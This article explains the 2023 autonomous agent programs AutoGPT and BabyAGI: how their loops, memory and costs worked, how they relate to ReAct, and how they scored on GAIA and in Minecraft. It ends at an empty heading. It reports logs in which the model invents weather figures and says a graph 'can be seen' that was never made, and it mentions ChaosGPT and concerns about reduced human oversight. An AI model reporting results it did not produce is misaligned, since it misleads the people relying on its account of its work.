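# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the 2023 autonomous agents: why a cheap idea had to wait for better models

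## What was the 2023 wave of autonomous agents, and what was expected of it?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that appeared within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Each took a goal from its user in plain English and passed it to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released on 14 March that year. The program then called the model repeatedly to split the goal into smaller tasks and work through them without further instructions from the user. Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. Copies and variations soon followed, and people began calling all these programs "autonomous agents".

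The programs drew enormous attention but seldom finished a real task. Much the same loops can do long tasks with the models of 2025 and 2026, which makes the episode a useful case for anyone forecasting AI progress. Some simple ideas make existing models more capable immediately, while others do little until a better model arrives, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind an idea is.

### Models, scaffolds and loops

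A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions, a stage known as post-training. The model still produces only text, and on its own it cannot open a web page, save a file or retrieve last week's conversation. It also cannot use any text outside its context window, which is the limit on how much it can take in at once.

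To make a model do more than produce text, a programmer writes a program around it, which researchers call a scaffold (or a harness, or a wrapper). The scaffold writes the model's prompts, runs tools such as a search engine, and feeds the results back. An agent loop is a scaffold that repeats a cycle in which the model chooses an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the model receives the result.

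Suppose the goal is a report on the best headphones. The scaffold, the program surrounding GPT-4, sends the model the goal and a list of commands it may use, and GPT-4 replies with a command to search the web. The scaffold runs the search, pastes the results into a new prompt and asks for the next command. This repeats until GPT-4 replies that it has finished or the user stops the program. GPT-4 does not change during this process, so any apparent persistence or memory comes from the scaffold.

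*Agents on the Brain*, an essay the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital published soon after 21 April 2023, uses restaurant bookings to show how the ambition grows. A user can look up the best restaurants in a city with a language model alone. An agent can find the highest-rated restaurant with a free table and book it. An autonomous agent would be asked to book a table for two at a restaurant that suits the user's diary and tastes, and would make every decision in between.

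Elicitation means getting better performance out of an existing model by changing how it is used, with little or no further training. In a well-known example from 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt sharply raised GPT-3's scores on reasoning tests. The agent loop was a more ambitious attempt at elicitation. Its builders hoped that GPT-4 could already plan and carry out long tasks, and that the right sequence of prompts would bring out this ability.

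The idea also took very little computing power to develop compared with training a model. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an article in a newsletter for AI engineers from about two weeks after the releases, stressed that neither project involved training a model or any real advance in machine learning. Both put existing models and known prompting patterns inside an endless loop. BabyAGI's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code. AutoGPT, at about 7,300 lines, was larger but still a small program. Herd's *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that BabyAGI took about three days to make and that GPT-4 wrote all of the code.

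The agents were cheap to develop but expensive to run. OpenAI charged at least 3 cents for every thousand tokens (word fragments) that GPT-4 read and 6 cents for every thousand it wrote. At those prices, a step that read 4,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost 15 cents, and a run of a hundred such steps cost $15, even if it produced nothing useful.

### From release to archive

Nakajima came first by two days. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a pretend start-up co-founder, a trend called "HustleGPT", and wondered whether software could run the entire company. Kahn (2023) reports in the Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima built a prototype and posted about it, and that a friend who saw the post came up with the name. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, which BabyAGI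 was not.) Nakajima realised only afterwards that his program would work better as a general task-doer than as a founder. An early copy of the code, GitHub's *babyagi*, dates the original "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" to 28 March 2023 and describes BabyAGI as a pared-down version of it. Nakajima released that version on 2 April.

Richards had put AutoGPT, then spelled Auto-GPT, on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. He had first tried to build an agent that would email him the day's AI news. According to Fast Company, the attempt convinced him that existing models struggled with long-term planning and could not adjust their approach as results came in. He built AutoGPT to address both problems. On 1 April he gave it the ability to write and run its own Python code.

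Imitators appeared within days. AgentGPT ran a restricted version of AutoGPT in a web browser, for people who did not want to install anything. Gizmodo found that it offered few controls and that the demo eventually shut off. Camel added a second agent that took the human's role and directed the first. One user gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It reportedly did no more than look up nuclear weapons and post disparaging remarks about humanity on Twitter.

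By mid-April AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, and journalists had begun to use its name for autonomous agents in general. On 21 April, as Sequoia Capital noted, it passed 100,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It had more stars than the programming language Go or Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run their servers. BabyAGI had 12,000 stars.

Both projects later changed. Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in October 2023 to develop AutoGPT further, and the program gradually became a platform on which people build their own agents. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* now describes it as a framework for creating and coordinating teams of agents that automate workflows.

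Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI as a snapshot from September 2024 and gave its name to a different experiment, a framework in which an agent writes and stores the functions it needs. On the *BabyAGI* page of PyPI, the public library of Python software, he explains that earlier efforts to expand BabyAGI had persuaded him that the best route to a general agent was the simplest program able to build itself. He also warns that the new version is "not meant for production use" and that he has never held a job as a developer.

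### What the programs were supposed to do

Whether AutoGPT underdelivered should be judged against what its makers and the press told users it would do, which was to take an open-ended goal and finish it unattended. By its GitHub stars and $12 million in funding, the project was a great success, but giving a star takes one click, and the funding was a bet on what AutoGPT might become.

Richards told Vice in early April 2023 that he had built AutoGPT to apply GPT-4 to broader and harder problems that "require long-term planning and multiple steps" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). His first demonstration was an agent for developing and running businesses with "the sole goal of increasing your net worth". On 14 April, Sabrina Ortiz of ZDNET wrote that users could state the end goal and "the application will self-produce every prompt necessary to complete the task", a passage BillK (2023) shared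 with a mailing list the next day in *What is Auto-GPT?*. Kahn wrote on 15 April that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to win Twitter followers, or create and run a content-marketing business.

Neither program was fully autonomous by default. AutoGPT stopped before each step and waited for the user to approve it. A "continuous mode" removed the approvals, but Latent Space described that mode as very likely to go wrong and in need of close monitoring. According to Kahn's article, Nakajima's original version of BabyAGI did not carry out its answers at all. It produced text about tasks, and other developers had to attach the tools that would let it act. LangChain, a company that makes components for such programs, introduced BabyAGI in its *BabyAGI User Guide* as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

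The programs arguably met a weaker expectation, that they would save users some work. In *On AutoGPT*, a long post from April, the widely read AI commentator Mowshowitz (2023) asked what AutoGPT had actually accomplished and answered, "Nothing, absolutely nothing". He then conceded that this was not quite fair, since some users reported that it was good at market research and faster than putting the questions to GPT-4 themselves. But nearly all the favourable reports described things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do anyway. The loop perhaps saved users some prompting, which is a real convenience but far less than a business that runs itself.

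### The forecasts

The people building with the new tools were the most enthusiastic. On 1 April, Richards announced AutoGPT's code-running feature, claiming that it let AutoGPT "recursively debug, develop and self-improve", as quoted by Gizmodo. By 12 April, a popular Twitter account was calling AutoGPT "the next BIG thing in AI" and claiming there was a groundbreaking update every hour, in a post reproduced by the blog Learning Ecosystems.

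Latent Space made the more considered case, arguing that generative AI already had four obviously profitable uses (writing, art, assistants for office workers and programmers, and chat) and that, with agents, "the fifth killer app is here". It also offered a rule of thumb that whenever a company trains a model for a special task, programmers can do the same job sooner, though less efficiently, by writing software on top of a general model. If the rule had held for agents, people writing scaffolds would have achieved good planning before the companies training models did.

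The same Latent Space article that proclaimed agents the killer app also gave the main reason to doubt that they would work properly soon. Microsoft researchers had singled out planning as a notable weakness of GPT-4, and the article concluded that agents would probably need "further foundation model advancement" before they could plan reliably. It compared the agents of 2023 to the self-driving cars of about 2015 and predicted that people would hand over control gradually during the following decade.

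Investors were optimistic about the agents' potential but unsure how well they would work. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital told Kahn in mid-April that there was "definitely an exciting opportunity here", but that much would depend on which tasks suited the agents and how robust they were when many people gave them unusual ones. Sequoia Capital imagined specialised agents hiring one another and judged that the technology was "just starting to get good". It also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how useful the programs were for real work. The hurdles it listed included agents that broke a problem down sensibly but then handled the parts badly, the cost of repeated calls to the model, and agents' learning almost nothing from one run to the next.

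People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI took the programs more seriously than most, because they were thinking about the next few versions. In a post that had appeared by 12 April 2023, Herd thought it very likely that agent loops would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM" (large language model). He drew on psychology to argue that human thought relies on breaking problems into parts, checking progress and remembering what one has already tried, and that a loop adds rough equivalents of these to a model that lacks them. He granted that the existing programs were limited and error-prone, but their developers had built them in days, so he expected improvements to come easily too. He wrote that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking things up and doing them.

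Safety writers disagreed about whether this was bad news. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety described the agents as "still in their infancy" and prone to repeating their mistakes, but also as a step towards dangerous deployment, because they reduce human oversight of what an AI system does. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the agents were good news, because they keep their goals in ordinary language that anyone can read, which makes their behaviour easier to predict than that of other designs.

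Mowshowitz welcomed the programs for a different reason, which he called the "agent overhang". He thought people were clearly going to turn language models into agents, whatever anyone advised. If they started while models were too weak to do much harm, agents would improve gradually and the world would have some warning, whereas if they all waited until models were very capable, the first real agents would be powerful and arrive suddenly. The argument works only if most of an agent's ability comes from the underlying model, so that the same loop becomes more powerful with a better model.

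He therefore predicted that AutoGPT and its relatives would remain "severely limited" in the short term, and that it would be fair to call them "overhyped". The useful agents would be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded" than the originals, with people checking their work. The agents would perform much better with the next generation of models, and versions built on GPT-5 would be far more robust and "a lot scarier". He guessed that economically important effects would begin with something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model was slow to come. He warned that he was thinking aloud and would probably look silly by the end of May.

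### The early doubts

Some of the first doubters had tried the programs themselves. One commenter under Herd's post had spent several days with both BabyAGI and AutoGPT and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful planning out of them. The model went off track even when writing a batch of blog posts from a list. The commenter's explanation was that the model loses its apparent coherence without a person to guide it, because users in an ordinary chat constantly give hints, reject bad answers and reword questions, which helps far more than anyone had noticed. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* likewise reported that BabyAGI had limited ability beyond making lists and needed a good deal of handholding to produce working code.

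Professional reviewers had similar experiences. Will Knight of Wired asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, and it failed to find the right one. Avram Piltch wrote in Tom's Hardware on 22 April that the program "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it didn't ask what the user really wanted or let the user correct it along the way. He still saw "a ton of potential" and expected better language models to help.

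Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was both enthusiastic and doubtful about the agents. In early April he called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", a line that their admirers repeated widely. He also pointed out that GPT models, unlike people, are unaware of their own limits, such as their finite context window and weak mental arithmetic, and that an unlucky piece of output can send a whole run "off the rails". A model in a loop may do a sum badly instead of using a calculator, then base its next twenty steps on the wrong answer.

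By the end of April 2023, hardly anyone who had looked closely at the programs claimed that they worked, but people disagreed about what would fix them. Herd expected the agents to get smarter with every improvement to the model or the program around it. Mowshowitz also saw plenty of easy fixes to the surrounding program, but he thought the large gains depended on new models, as did Piltch and Latent Space. Another commenter on Herd's post took ChaosGPT's aimless behavior as some evidence that connecting GPT models would never produce general intelligence, but allowed that it might conceivably work with GPT-5 or a later model.

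The most thorough sceptic was the writer Sarah Constantin, whose argument Mowshowitz discusses at length. She held that a true agent needs a causal model of the world, and goals that stay fixed even when its way of describing the world changes. She thought language models had neither, and that researchers were nowhere near supplying them. She did not expect AI with these abilities in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. Mowshowitz replied that any decent model of the world must already contain causes, that years of tinkering with scaffolds would probably make goals stable enough, and that the rewards for success were too large for people to stop trying. The failures of GPT-4 agents in 2023 were consistent with both positions, so settling the matter required running a better model in the same loop.

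Herd returned to his forecast after OpenAI's o1 and similar models had appeared. He wrote that progress on agents had been "a bit slower than I expected". He had assumed that a model would reason well step by step as soon as a program prompted it to, but that took the specialised training these newer models had received. The agents had also read web pages badly until models could see the pages as images. Both problems lay in the underlying model, so improving the 150-line loop could not have fixed them.

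## How did AutoGPT and BabyAGI work?

BabyAGI is a to-do list that a language model keeps rewriting. AutoGPT is closer to a chat in which a program takes the user's place. Each message from the model contains a command, and the program replies with the result. In both designs, the model's only input is the prompt that the program assembles for each step, so the main design choice is which text the program keeps.

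### BabyAGI's to-do list

BabyAGI's user supplied an objective, which stayed fixed for the whole run, and the first task for its task list. *babyagi_scala*, the programmer waynejo's translation of an early version into Scala, used "Solve world hunger" as the objective and "Develop a task list" as the first task.

After that the program repeated a cycle of three calls to the model. LangChain's Python version, which keeps Nakajima's design but lets the user swap the model and the database, works like this:

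```
objective = "Write a weather report for SF today"
queue = ["Make a todo list"]
store = empty
repeat:
    task    = take the first item off the queue
    related = names of the 5 past tasks whose results best match the objective
    result  = model("Perform this task", objective, related, task)
    store.add(result, labelled with the name of the task)
    new     = model("Create new tasks", objective, result, task, queue)
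    queue   = queue + new
    queue   = model("Tidy and reorder these tasks", objective, queue)
until the cycle limit, if the user has set one
```

Developers usually describe the three calls as three agents, one for execution, one for task creation and one for prioritisation. They are really one model with three different prompts. (The model need not be GPT-4, either. waynejo's translation calls text-davinci-003, an older and cheaper OpenAI model.)

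The execution prompt contains the objective, the names of some earlier tasks and the current task. Without added tools, the model "performs" the task only by writing about it.

The task creation prompt contains the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it and the tasks still waiting. The model is supposed to return an array of new tasks that don't overlap with the waiting ones. But the Python code, which the newsletter article *The Rise of BabyAGI* reproduces, splits the reply at every line break, so any line the model writes becomes a task, even a stray remark. In waynejo's translation, the reply is also limited to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, which leaves room for perhaps half a dozen short tasks.

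The third prompt sends the whole list back to the model with instructions to clean up the formatting and put the tasks in a sensible order without removing any. The program then replaces its list with the model's reply, so any task the model leaves out is lost.

BabyAGI's memory is a vector database. The program sends each result to an embedding model, which converts the text into a list of numbers (1,536 in LangChain's version). Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the program can find related text by looking for the nearest lists. Nakajima used a commercial database called Pinecone. In Fortune, Kahn describes it as a kind of memory that lets GPT-4 refer back to documents or its own earlier answers.

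BabyAGI got much less from this memory. The program searches with the objective rather than the current task, so it runs the same search in every cycle. It takes the five closest matches and passes on only the names of those tasks, without their results. When the model writes a weather report, for example, its prompt may show that it has already checked the temperature but not what the temperature was. In waynejo's translation, the code fetches the names but never puts them in the prompt. That mistake may come from Nakajima's first version or from the translation.

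The full text of a result therefore appears in only one later prompt, the task creation prompt in the same cycle. After that, the model receives only any details of the result that it copied into the names of new tasks.

IBM's *What is BabyAGI?* describes the loop as running until the list is empty or some other stop condition applies. But the list is unlikely to become empty, because the program requests new tasks after completing each one, and none of the three prompts includes an instruction to check whether the objective has been achieved. LangChain's version stops on its own only when it reaches a limit on the number of cycles, even if the list is empty, so a user who sets no limit has to stop it by hand.

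### A weather report for San Francisco

LangChain published the log of a run that used the objective and first task in the outline above, had no tools, and was limited to three cycles. The log records the tasks and replies. The second column of the table comes from the code, which determines what each execution prompt contains.

| Cycle | Earlier tasks named in the prompt | Task | Model's reply |
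|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Make a todo list | Four steps, ending with publishing the report |
| 2 | Make a todo list | Gather data on the day's expected temperature range | 55 to 68°F |
| 3 | Make a todo list; gather data on the expected temperature range | Check the current weather conditions | 65°F and clear, with a range for the day of 60 to 70°F |

The model had no access to weather data, so it made up all these figures. It gave one temperature range in the second cycle and a different one in the third. The code shows how this could happen. By the third cycle, the database contained the range of 55 to 68°F, but the execution prompt included only the name of the task that had produced it, so the model had to make up the temperatures again.

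The task of creating the report fell from third in the queue after the first cycle to eighth after the second, because the model had added five new tasks, such as researching historical weather patterns, and put all of them first. The run ended after nine calls to the model, without a report.

Tasks could also disappear from the list. In a similar run in LangChain's JavaScript guide, ten tasks were waiting while the model worked on its second task. Eight of them were missing from the next version of the list, including a check for weather warnings and the forecast for the next 24 hours. This presumably happened at the reordering step, despite the instruction not to remove anything.

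LangChain attributed the lack of concrete results in that run to BabyAGI's lack of tools. The same guide has a third log in which the model could search the web. The search tool helped in the first cycle, when the model did not write the requested to-do list but reported that San Francisco was sunny, with a temperature of 70°F, light winds and low humidity. This arguably already met the objective, which was a short weather report for that day.

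The program could not detect this and ran for nine more cycles. The model generated tasks about the next few days, then the past week, then the past month. Two tasks required a graph, which it had no tool to create. It returned only a caption for the first, and for the second it replied that the forecast "can be seen in the graph created". In the fifth cycle it researched the average wind speed over the past month and got 3.2 metres per second. It repeated the task in the tenth cycle and got 2.7. The task creation prompt lists the tasks that are still waiting but not those already finished, so the model could easily propose a finished task again.

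A search tool therefore gave the model real information to work with, but the program in these logs still had no test for when to stop, and it still separated results from the tasks that needed them. Three short demonstrations can't show how often this happened, but the behaviour follows quite directly from the code, and other users saw similar things. About a month after BabyAGI's release, the software company SEP asked it to write a short summary of the history of neural networks. In SEP's *How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities*, the list reaches 19 tasks by the seventh cycle, including tasks on the potential of neural networks in drug discovery and the ethics of autonomous weapons.

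### AutoGPT's conversation

AutoGPT has no separate list of tasks. It keeps one long conversation with GPT-4, and the model's plan is part of that conversation. The following outline describes the program as it stood in April 2023:

```
ask the user for a name, a role and up to five goals
history = empty
store = empty
repeat:
    prompt = name + role + goals + constraints + commands + reply format
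    prompt = prompt + stored passages that resemble the recent history
    prompt = prompt + as much of the recent history as will fit
    reply  = model(prompt)
    unless in continuous mode: ask the user to approve the command
    result = run the command in the reply
    history.add(reply, result)
    store.add(reply, result)
until the model chooses to shut down or the user stops the program
```

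The prompt opens with the model's name, role and goals. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the model is named "Story-GPT", its role is to write stories autonomously, and its only goal is to write a short story about flowers. In *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy of the prompt from 19 April, the three goals are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage multiple businesses. Both openings also include an instruction to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications".

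A list of constraints comes next, followed by the commands and the information the model has to fill in for each. To search the web, for example, the model gives the command "google" and a search phrase. To read a page, it gives "browse_website", the address and a question to answer from the page. The command "start_agent" opens a separate session with a language model so that GPT-4 can give it a smaller task. SEP also lists reading and writing files, analysing and running code, and turning audio into text among AutoGPT's abilities.

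GPT-4 has to reply in JSON, a format that other software can read reliably. LangChain's version of the prompt states the format and adds that a standard Python function must be able to process the reply. The form has a place for the model's thoughts, its reasoning, its plan, a criticism of its own work, and finally one command. SEP gives an example in which AutoGPT is preparing a podcast about software products:

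- **Thoughts:** start by searching for recent topics for a news segment.
- **Reasoning:** the segment would interest listeners and help to identify people to interview.
- **Plan:** run a Google search, save the most relevant articles to a file, and use them to write the segment.
- **Criticism:** make sure that the articles are relevant, and don't spend too long on this.

The program acts only on the command, but the other parts of the reply can affect what happens next because GPT-4 receives them again as part of the conversation. Asking for them is a form of elicitation, much like adding "let's think step by step" to a question. However, SEP noticed that AutoGPT's actions did not always seem to reflect its self-criticism.

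SEP called continuous mode, which skipped the user's approval, "a questionable idea" for a program that could run code and change files. The constraints included the line "No user assistance" in both modes, so GPT-4 operated as if no user were involved, even when one was approving each action.

The program did little beyond this. The developer who posted the Story-GPT prompt had spent a night copying it into GPT-4 by hand and running the loop without AutoGPT. This worked well enough to reveal several bugs and missing commands in the original.

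### What AutoGPT remembered

AutoGPT's short-term memory was the recent part of the conversation. Standard GPT-4 had a context window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, which had to hold the instructions, the history and the reply. The program therefore included as many recent messages as would fit and left out the older ones. In one of the constraints, the model was told that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should "immediately save important information to files".

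These files were one kind of long-term memory, and the other was a vector database like BabyAGI's, but AutoGPT made better use of it. The program searched for passages that resembled the recent conversation, so the search changed as the work went on, and it put the passages themselves into the prompt instead of just their titles. This also explains the odd constraint that the model should think about similar events in order to recall past ones. A language model can't search a database by thinking, but if it writes about a similar event, those words enter the conversation, and the program's next search might find the right passage.

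Suppose that the goal is again a report on the best headphones. What follows is an illustration and not a published log.

In the first step, GPT-4 receives the goal and the list of commands and chooses a web search. In the second, it also receives the search results, picks a long review and submits a question about which pair has the best battery life. The program returns only a short answer, because the full page might fill the context window. If the review also warns that the pair with the best battery life tends to break at the hinge, GPT-4 never receives that warning, because its question was only about battery life. In the third step, it saves the battery figures to a file.

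By the fifteenth step, the first three no longer fit in the prompt. The prompt still contains the goal, the latest few steps and any passages returned by the database search. If any of this text mentions the file, GPT-4 can open it and continue. Otherwise, GPT-4 has no information that the file exists, and the sensible next step is to search for headphones again. A user would see AutoGPT start over for no apparent reason.

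The developers had to lose some information, though they could choose which. *Decoding Auto-GPT*, an explanation of the program, describes a cycle that begins by filling the prompt with summarised information. A summary covers more steps in the same space by leaving out detail, and the program has to drop that detail before anyone knows what the task will need.

### The price of a run

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the goals, instructions and history again at every step, and OpenAI charged for all of it. Take a step late in a run, when the prompt nearly fills the context window. At 3 cents per thousand tokens in and 6 cents per thousand out, a step with 7,000 tokens in and 500 out cost:

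(7 × $0.03) + (0.5 × $0.06) = $0.21 + $0.03 = $0.24

Fifty such steps would cost $12. GPT-4 would read 350,000 tokens and write only 25,000, so $10.50 of the $12 would pay for input, much of it text the model had already received in earlier steps.

Leaving out old messages at least limited this cost. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the conversation and the program kept everything, the fiftieth step would need 50,000 tokens of input. The whole run would need 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 1,275,000 tokens of input, which would cost about $38. GPT-4 could not have completed such a run anyway, because the conversation would have exceeded its context window by the ninth step.

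BabyAGI's prompts were much shorter because they contained no conversation, but each task needed three calls, two of them just to manage the list. In a run like the ten-cycle weather search, where the first answer was good enough, nearly all the money went to unnecessary work.

Whether $12 is a reasonable price depends on whether the run produces a good market research report or just a list of half-finished searches. The calculation doesn't account for failed runs, and the failure rate matters more than the price of a step. If only one run in five produced something useful, each useful result would cost $60, plus the time someone spent finding it among the failures.

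### What was new

Researchers had already connected language models to tools before 2023. In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI published *WebGPT*, in which a version of GPT-3 answered questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, which it then cited in its answer. The researchers had trained the model further to do this, first on recordings of people using the same browser and then on people's judgements of which answers were better.

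Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs described a more general arrangement in *MRKL Systems* (2022). MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for "modular reasoning, knowledge and language". A router passes each question to whichever module suits it, such as a calculator, a database, a currency converter or the language model itself. This way, sums can go to a calculator instead of a language model that is poor at arithmetic.

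The closest forerunner is *ReAct* (short for "reasoning and acting"), which Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. In ReAct, the model writes a thought and then an action. The program carries out the action and adds the outcome to the prompt as an observation, and the model then writes its next thought.

One question in the paper is which device, apart from the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote was originally designed for. The model's first thought is to search Wikipedia for the Apple Remote. The observation mentions a media program called Front Row, so the model's next thought is to search for that. The search finds no exact match but suggests a page called "Front Row (software)", which the model tries next. According to the page, the keyboard's function keys also control the program, and the model finishes with that answer. The second and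 third searches depend on what the model has just read, so it could not have planned them at the start.

The main version of ReAct required no further training. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model followed the pattern. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt, compared with 45% when it acted without writing down its thoughts. This is good evidence that the basic cycle worked, at least on short tasks with a clear goal.

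AutoGPT's cycle is essentially the same as ReAct's. Its thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism are a longer version of ReAct's thought, its command is the action, and the result is the observation. Unlike ReAct, AutoGPT described the required format without giving worked examples, and relied on GPT-4 to follow the description. In LangChain's version of BabyAGI with web search, BabyAGI's outer loop decided what the tasks should be, and the program handed each one to a small ReAct agent.

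This outer loop was the most distinctive addition of 2023. On PyPI, Nakajima credits the original BabyAGI with introducing "task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents". That is fair if it refers to a list of tasks that the program stores and the model keeps extending. But planning itself was not new, since ReAct's model already broke questions into parts in its thoughts. The user still set the main goal and the model generated the tasks beneath it, so the common description of the 2023 agents as generating their own goals goes a little too far.

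The 2023 programs also had no fixed end. ReAct's model finished a question by giving an answer, and the researchers limited it to seven steps on the Wikipedia questions after finding that more did not help. BabyAGI's model had no way to end a run. AutoGPT's model could shut down, but a goal such as increasing someone's net worth has no clear end point.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI could run indefinitely, so a run would eventually outgrow the context window, and the programs needed a memory outside the prompt. ReAct didn't need one because seven steps fit easily into a single prompt, which gave the model its full history. Researchers had tested ReAct's cycle on tasks of that length, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran it for fifty steps or more, with GPT-4 deciding what to do next based on whatever part of its earlier work the program had kept.

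## How well did the agents do when they were tested?

The scores from 2023 vary widely by task. AutoGPT's method, running on GPT-4, completed nearly half of a set of simulated household chores, but AutoGPT answered only one of 245 research questions that took people about ten minutes each. None of the main score tables includes BabyAGI. The evidence comes from tests of AutoGPT itself, versions of it that researchers rebuilt for experiments, and other GPT-4 agents with a similar loop.

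### Research questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of AutoGPT as a general assistant. The researchers and paid annotators wrote 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark it, and the answer should not appear on the web in plain text. The researchers came from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT itself, so the test was unlikely to be biased against AutoGPT.

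The questions fall into three levels:

- **Level 1** (146 questions) generally needs one tool at most and no more than five steps. One question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website.
- **Level 2** (245 questions) needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. One question comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020.
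- **Level 3** (75 questions) can need any number of steps and tools. One question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify one of them, find the group he belonged to, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space.

The boundaries are loose. The person who wrote the acne question recorded eight steps, although it counts as Level 1.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
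|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, but AutoGPT scored higher at that level in their own table. It led by about eight questions, and GPT-4's score varied by a few points from run to run, so AutoGPT's loop may have helped slightly or not at all.

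Richards had built AutoGPT for problems with many steps, but on the longer Level 2 questions its loop seems to have made GPT-4 do worse. AutoGPT got one question right, while GPT-4 alone got about six. GPT-4 alone could not open a web page, so it probably got those right because it remembered some of the facts from its training.

Comparing AutoGPT with GPT-4 using plugins is more revealing. Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT browse the web, read documents or do calculations. For each question, the researchers chose up to three plugins by hand or switched on a mode in which GPT-4 could run code. AutoGPT had to choose its own tools, so the comparison is not quite fair to it. The researchers treat the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable tools that it selected automatically.

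Once a person had chosen its plugins, GPT-4 worked through the questions itself. One question asks for the colour of the object that James Bond hides under at the end of *Goldfinger*. GPT-4 searched for the object's colour, read a page about the ending, searched again for the colour of the parachute, and correctly answered orange and white. AutoGPT ran the same cycle of searching and reading. GPT-4 could evidently answer some GAIA questions this way, but it did much worse under AutoGPT than when a person chose its plugins. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompt or its settings for GPT-4 were the cause, and said that AutoGPT needed a new evaluation.

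AutoGPT was also slow, averaging 7.6 minutes for a Level 1 question and 11.7 for a Level 2 question. Human annotators were slightly faster, and GPT-4 with plugins took less than 40 seconds. These averages come from a sample of 20 questions. If they held for the whole set, AutoGPT took about 53 minutes per correct answer at Level 1, where a person needed about seven, and about 48 hours to get its single correct answer at Level 2.

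*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports scores on the 300 GAIA questions whose answers are secret. AutoGPT scored 5%, GPT-4 alone scored 4%, and FRIDAY, another agent program that calls GPT-4, scored 24.25%. So AutoGPT's design accounts for part of its low score. Agents using newer models have since scored much higher on GAIA. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Claude Opus 4 answers 64.8% of the 165 public questions.

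### Minecraft

Unlike GAIA's questions, the video game Minecraft gives an agent signs of whether it is on the right track, because a character either has the materials for a tool or doesn't. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces an agent that plays the game by having GPT-4 write short programs to control a character, and compares it with AutoGPT.

AutoGPT could not play Minecraft, so the researchers rebuilt its method for the game. GPT-4 split a goal into subgoals and worked through them in a ReAct-style loop. It received the character's state, messages from the game and any errors in its code. The researchers had a rival system to promote, but they do seem to have given the rebuilt version the same information as their own agent.

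In the first experiment, each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds of prompting to make wooden tools, then stone, iron and diamond ones. AutoGPT made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs but never a diamond one. ReAct made no tools, nor did Reflexion, a version of ReAct in which the model also reflects on its mistakes. AutoGPT's method of splitting a goal into subgoals therefore seems to have helped here, which is some of the best evidence in its favour.

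AutoGPT was still very inefficient, needing 92 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, while Voyager needed 6. For iron tools, the averages were 135 and 21. Voyager also made a diamond tool in one run out of three. These averages are rough. The paper gives a spread of plus or minus 103 rounds for AutoGPT's iron tools, which is too wide for three runs that all ended within 160.

The second experiment put the character in a new world with no possessions and asked for one of four items, such as a compass or a golden sword, within 50 rounds. Each agent had three attempts at each item:

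| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's stored programs | 4 |
| Voyager without its stored programs | 11 |
| Voyager | 12 |

Voyager saves each program that works and reuses it later, and Wang and colleagues emphasise that giving these programs to AutoGPT improved its results. But Voyager succeeded almost as often without them, although it took longer. Both agents used GPT-4, and in this experiment both used it to split the task into subgoals.

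The main remaining difference was that Voyager had a separate step for judging success. After each attempt, it made a separate call to GPT-4, gave it the character's current state, and asked whether the subgoal was complete and, if not, what to change. AutoGPT received the same kind of feedback from the game but had no such step. Twelve attempts are not many, but a gap between none and eleven is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that GPT-4 could already do these tasks and that AutoGPT's loop was missing something fairly simple.

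### Shopping and household chores

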